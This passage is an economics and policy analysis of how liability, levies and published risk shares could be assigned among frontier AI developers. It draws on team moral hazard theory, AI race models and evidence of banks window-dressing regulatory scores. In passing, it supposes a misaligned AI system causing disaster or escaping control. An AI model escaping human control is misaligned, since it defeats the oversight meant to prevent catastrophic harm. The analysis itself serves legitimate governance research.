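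The other solution is to let the payments add up to more or less than the total. In Border's example, every worker gets a bonus if the team reaches its target and nothing if it falls short, so everyone loses the bonus if one person slacks. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that payments can sometimes equal the total and still deter slacking if the workers dislike risk. Rasmusen's "massacre" contract punishes all but one of them after a bad result. A law that spared one developer after an AI disaster, regardless of how that developer had behaved, would be hard to defend.

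### Charging everyone for the whole harm

Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, applied Holmström's idea to farms that pollute the same river. A regulator can measure the total pollution but cannot cheaply trace it to particular farms. Segerson proposed setting a target and charging each farm for the entire excess, as though that farm alone had caused it. Each farm would receive a subsidy when pollution was below the target. A fixed penalty for missing the target could replace or supplement these payments.

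Suppose the expected damage from the three developers is 400 if none of them takes precautions and 100 if they all do. The regulator sets the target at 100, so the developers expect to pay nothing if all three are careful. If only A skips its precaution, the expected damage rises to 200 and each developer has to pay the full excess of 100. That is more than the 40 A saved, but B and C have to pay it too, although they were careful. The regulator collects 300 in total for an excess of 100.

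Segerson saw no reason why environmental charges should equal the damage, but a developer that pays for a rival's carelessness may disagree. The subsidies can also be excessive, because each polluter gets credit for the whole improvement. To set the rates, the regulator has to know what precautions cost and how much each one helps.

Karp (1998), in *Nonpoint Source Pollution Taxes and Excessive Tax Burden*, notes that a charge on total pollution works only if polluters are large enough to notice their own effect on the total. The leading AI developers probably are, unlike car drivers. Charging each firm for only a fraction of the total would weaken its reason to cut pollution, so the regulator would need a higher rate to reach the same target. Karp also found that firms can end up paying less than they would under a tax on their own emissions if the regulator raises the rate whenever pollution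 exceeds the target, because this gives them an extra reason to keep pollution down.

If the threat of a charge is enough to change behaviour, a regulator may not have to collect it. *Nonpoint Pollution Control* (2003) develops this approach. Karp cites a Florida law that raises land taxes if farms around the Everglades fail to reduce their combined phosphorus pollution.

Regulators can measure a river's pollution at a monitoring station, but they have no equivalent for AI risk. A regulator could charge every developer for the industry's total number of break-ins by AI agents, but it would depend on the developers to detect and report many of the break-ins.

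### Liability beyond what one company can pay

If investigators can establish whose system caused the harm, the law can make its developer pay for all of it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm from their models, even if they had not been careless. In the opening example, A would bear the full 100 and take the precaution. But a company cannot pay more than it has, so its expected payments stop rising once the damage exceeds its wealth.

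Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that the rest of the industry pay what the company responsible for a disaster cannot. The proposal is modelled on the American system in which insurers cover the obligations of an insurer that fails. Each AI firm's share of the remaining bill would be proportional to its riskiness, which a formula would approximate from inputs such as computing power, number of model parameters and AI revenue. Friedman expects firms to watch one another more closely if they have to pay for one another's disasters.

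Suppose three equally risky firms, A, B and C, could each pay $20 billion, and a catastrophe would do $60 billion of damage. Each firm could spend $500 million to make a catastrophe from its own systems one percentage point less likely, which would reduce the expected damage by $600 million. Under ordinary liability, A would not spend the money, because it would save only 1% of the $20 billion it can pay, or $200 million. Friedman's rule leaves A's calculation unchanged, because A still pays its own $20 billion first. But B and C would now each save $200 million from A's precaution too.

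The three firms could all agree to take the precaution. Each would then spend $500 million and save $600 million. However, a firm that secretly broke the agreement would spend nothing and still save $400 million from its rivals' precautions. The agreement therefore works only if the firms can observe one another's care, which is Holmström's problem again.

Friedman argues that AI firms are better placed than regulators to police other AI firms, because they understand the technology and can react faster. They might agree on outside audits, share tools for controlling AI, or set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. A mutual insurer seems the most promising option in a larger industry. With ten firms, firm A's nine rivals would each save only about $44 million from A's precaution, too little for any one of them to spend much on policing A. An insurer could act for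 all of them. Rivals may be reluctant to show each other their research, and cooperation could raise antitrust problems, so Friedman suggests an explicit antitrust exemption.

Sharing costs can also make the responsible firm less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. If the other firms began paying after A had paid $10 billion, A would save only $100 million by taking its precaution. Friedman's simplest safeguard is to make A exhaust its own funds first. But bankruptcy might interrupt valuable safety research or let a less scrupulous company buy A's assets, so Friedman would consider exceptions, perhaps treating the other firms' payments as loans that A must repay. Friedman notes that ordinary liability creates the same moral hazard, but victims bear the cost. Moving that cost to rivals is an improvement if they can influence A, and even if they can't, victims receive more money.

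The riskiness formula is a weaker part of the proposal. Friedman says safer firms would owe less, but none of the three suggested inputs (computing power, parameter count and revenue) measures safety. Testing a model for another six months would not reduce any of them, except revenue if sales were delayed. The formula would also need a hazard rate for each firm, and the evidence for those rates is weak.

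The pool would also be too small for the worst survivable disasters. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Nine firms paying $100 billion each would cover less than 6% of that, though they could easily cover the $125 billion of damage from Hurricane Katrina.

Legal and economic researchers disagree about how much liability can achieve. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, considers it inadequate for governing frontier AI and in some respects "actively perverse", and wants public bodies or neutral experts to examine the risks beforehand. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to AGI, argues that well-designed liability could deter even an existential catastrophe, after which nobody could sue. A developer cannot reliably tell in advance whether a misaligned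 system would cause a survivable disaster or a fatal one, so avoiding survivable disasters to escape liability also reduces the chance of a fatal one. This argument is weaker for harms with separate causes. Making a chatbot less likely to give bad medical advice, for example, may do nothing to stop a more capable system from escaping control.

### When developers are racing

A developer in a race also has to consider what happens if it loses. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they devote a larger share to speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

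In the model, a firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level. When there are more firms than that, it expects AGI to be bad even for the winner, but races anyway. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a firm may as well try to win because a catastrophe would harm it whether or not it had taken part.

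Suppose, for example, that winning is worth 10 to a firm, a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and whoever builds AGI has a 20% chance of causing one. The winner's expected result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that loses the race expects −20, so if somebody is going to build AGI, each firm wants to be the one. Friedman quotes Elon Musk giving a similar reason for speeding up work on AI and robots after earlier hesitation: "it's happening whether I do it or not".

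In this example, each firm has a with-and-without share of zero, because a rival would create the same 20% risk in its place. Telling the firms this would only give them another argument for racing, like the one in the dispute over marginal risk. A fee on every firm, regardless of who won, would not help either, because it would leave the gap between −12 and −20 unchanged. A fee of more than 8 on whichever firm built AGI would remove the advantage of winning, but the government would have to collect it beforehand.

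A levy also leaves developers with less to spend. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms spend some of the resources on safety, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. A levy in proportion to each developer's share of the risk could therefore reduce safety in an industry with few firms, even if regulators had calculated every share correctly. However, Shapley shares tend to reward mergers, and this would be less of a drawback because a race between fewer firms is safer in this model.

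Polborn earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but if anyone loosens them past an unknown threshold, everybody suffers a catastrophe. Only the loosest restrictions affect the risk, so a player that is stricter than its rivals gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. All the players therefore choose the same level of restriction, and the player that most values winning determines that level.

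In Polborn's numerical example, where the risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen, the formula is:

chance of catastrophe = 1 ÷ [1 + N² × (1 + v/N) ÷ ((N − 1) × d × v)]

N is the number of players, v is the value of winning to the player who wants it most (relative to the harm of a catastrophe), and d is how much a stronger technology helps a player win. In the table, v is 0.1, so winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe.

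| Players | Strength matters somewhat (d = 3) | Strength matters greatly (d = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

In a two-player race, a player whose technology is 10% stronger than the other's would win 57% of the time in the middle column and 95% in the last. Two is the most dangerous number of players because a small advantage is less likely to be enough to win against more rivals. The figures assume that the players settle on the safest stable outcome the model allows, but it is always stable for everyone to be as reckless as possible too.

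The two models differ on the effect of the number of competitors partly because they describe different kinds of race. In the 2026 model, firms compete to be first, and crowding draws resources away from safety. In the 2025 model, all the players have a technology to compete with, and the least restricted one determines the danger. A regulator would have to decide which model is closer to the real industry before encouraging mergers.

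In Polborn's model, measurements of current behaviour can also be misleading. Suppose there are three players, d is 3, and winning is worth 0.1 to A and 0.05 to B and C. They all choose the same restrictions, so tests would find them equally safe, and a proxy share might assign each a third of the 6.1% risk. But the risk would fall to 3.5% if A left and rise to 6.7% if B left. A's with-and-without share is 2.5 percentage points and B's is −0.6. A tax on A's winnings would make all three players more careful, while a tax on B's would not make anyone more careful.

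### How banks shrink at the end of the year

The Basel score, which determines how much extra capital the largest banks must hold, provides the best available evidence of how companies respond to a measured share. In the version researchers studied, 10 of the 12 indicators, making up nearly 87% of the score, came from a bank's accounts at the end of its financial year. A bank could therefore reduce its score by shrinking briefly at that time, a practice known as window dressing.

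In *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021) used quarterly data on 166 banks in the European Union from 2014 to 2020 to estimate what the scores would have been at other times of year. At year-end, scores fell by an average of about 5 basis points across all the banks, and by nearly 20 among those subject to the extra capital requirement. At some of those, the fall was more than 70 basis points, which is most of the distance between one surcharge level and the next. Without the year-end falls, up to 13 banks would have faced higher requirements, including three that avoided the list altogether. The 13 banks saved more than €31 billion of capital.

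The timing alone does not prove that the banks were trying to lower their scores, because some taxes and other fees also depend on year-end accounts, and customers may want to hold more cash at that time. *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) therefore compares banks near a boundary between surcharge levels, for which a small reduction could save a lot of capital, with banks further away. In data on 70 of the world's largest banks from 2010 to 2022, the two groups behaved similarly until the surcharge took effect in 2016. Afterwards, the banks near a boundary cut their derivatives significantly more at year-end than those further away.

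Naylor and colleagues attribute half of the fall in the face value of privately traded derivatives at each year-end to the scoring system. That half is about €30 trillion, or about 5% of the world total. These derivatives make up less than 7% of the score, so even a minor indicator can distort behaviour considerably. The evidence was weaker for repos, a form of short-term borrowing.

Other research supports this explanation. *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?* (Pliszka and Schlam, 2025) found that banks subject to the surcharge cut the relevant activities about twice as much as other banks did and reversed the cuts early the next year. The pattern was strongest near the boundaries and among banks with high surcharges. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2022) found that banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust made larger cuts.

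Banks' trade associations dispute this. In *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing*, the Financial Services Forum asks where the "smoking gun" is. The IIF (2024) calls manipulation of the scores a remote possibility because each score is relative to other banks' activity. If every bank shrank by 10%, no score would change. But if only one bank with 30% of the market shrank by 10%, its share would fall to 27.8% and its rivals' shares would rise. The ECB (2023) notes that mismeasurement therefore creates winners and losers. Relative scoring gives each bank another reason to shrink when its rivals do.

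Using averages over the year would make brief reductions much less rewarding. Garcia and colleagues cite an earlier study of American banks, in which greater use of quarterly averages eliminated much of the window dressing observed earlier. In 2024 the Basel Committee sought views on using averages for the score and saw advantages in daily figures. The IIF opposed daily and monthly averages and preferred quarter-end figures. A surcharge that rose smoothly with the score would also help, because no bank could save billions by moving just below a boundary.

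### How AI developers could reduce their measured shares

No regulator yet charges AI developers according to their shares of catastrophic risk, so any account of how they would respond is a prediction. If a developer's share depended on the computing power it used on one day of the year, it could postpone a large training run until the next day. Basing shares on averages over a longer period would prevent this, but only for activities the regulator measures.

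A developer could also keep its best models for internal use, where they would not add to its user count or revenue. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) explains why such secrecy could increase the danger. In its model, two firms develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, it exposes both to the risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can agree to hold back without a government forcing them to when this risk is high enough, but they race when it is low.

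In intermediate cases, each firm holds back partly because it expects that racing ahead would provoke its rival to race too. This works only if the rival finds out soon enough. With illustrative numbers in Fudenberg and Koh's formula, holding back is worth 40 to a firm, while racing ahead is worth 34 if the rival notices immediately and 42 if it never does. A charge that covered only public models would encourage developers to keep their progress private, which could make this restraint impossible. A regulator should therefore count internal models too, even if it cannot measure them very precisely.

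Charging for reported incidents gives developers a reason not to report them. Suppose each report costs a developer $10 million, and outsiders would discover a concealed incident 20% of the time. If the penalty on discovery were also $10 million, concealment would cost only $2 million on average. The penalty would have to exceed $50 million to make reporting cheaper. Even then, a developer could avoid both the charge and the penalty by not looking for incidents. A regulator would also have to reward good monitoring or inspect the developers' records itself.

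If the shares have to add up to the total, a developer can also save money by shifting blame, and with it part of its share, to a rival. For example, a developer and a company that had distilled its model could each blame the other. Segerson's method removes this incentive, because each developer pays for the whole harm whoever caused it. But it also gives developers a common interest in making the total look small, so they might keep quiet about one another's incidents.

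### How published shares could help

Published shares could also reward developers for being safer. In the opening example, A declined a precaution that cost 40 because it saved A only 33 in damages. If a lower published share also brought A at least 7 in extra profit, perhaps by attracting customers or reducing A's insurance premium, the precaution would be worth taking. Holmström's theorem still holds, because the extra money comes from outside the group that shares the damages. But this works only if A's share falls when it takes the precaution and customers care about the share.

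Reliable figures from an outside assessor might also help rivals trust one another. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. A company's own promise may not convince them, especially now that several developers have weakened their pledges to pause. In Polborn's model, though, one careful developer does not influence its rivals in this way unless the keenest competitor also agrees to restrain itself.

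Shares could help inspectors even if they are too rough to determine what each lab owes. Suppose three labs account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the risk, and an inspector has time to examine only one. Choosing at random would cover a third of the risk on average, while choosing the lab with the largest share would cover half. The inspector doesn't need exact percentages to make this choice, as long as the ranking is right. But if the labs had gamed their shares and reversed the ranking, the inspector would examine the safest lab and cover only 20% of the risk, which is worse than choosing at random.

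Garcia and colleagues recommend that bank supervisors use their own judgement as well as the formula, and inspectors of AI developers could do the same. They could choose most visits by share and some at random, so that a developer could not escape inspection merely by lowering its share. On each visit, they could also check the computing records and incident logs that the developer used to calculate its share.
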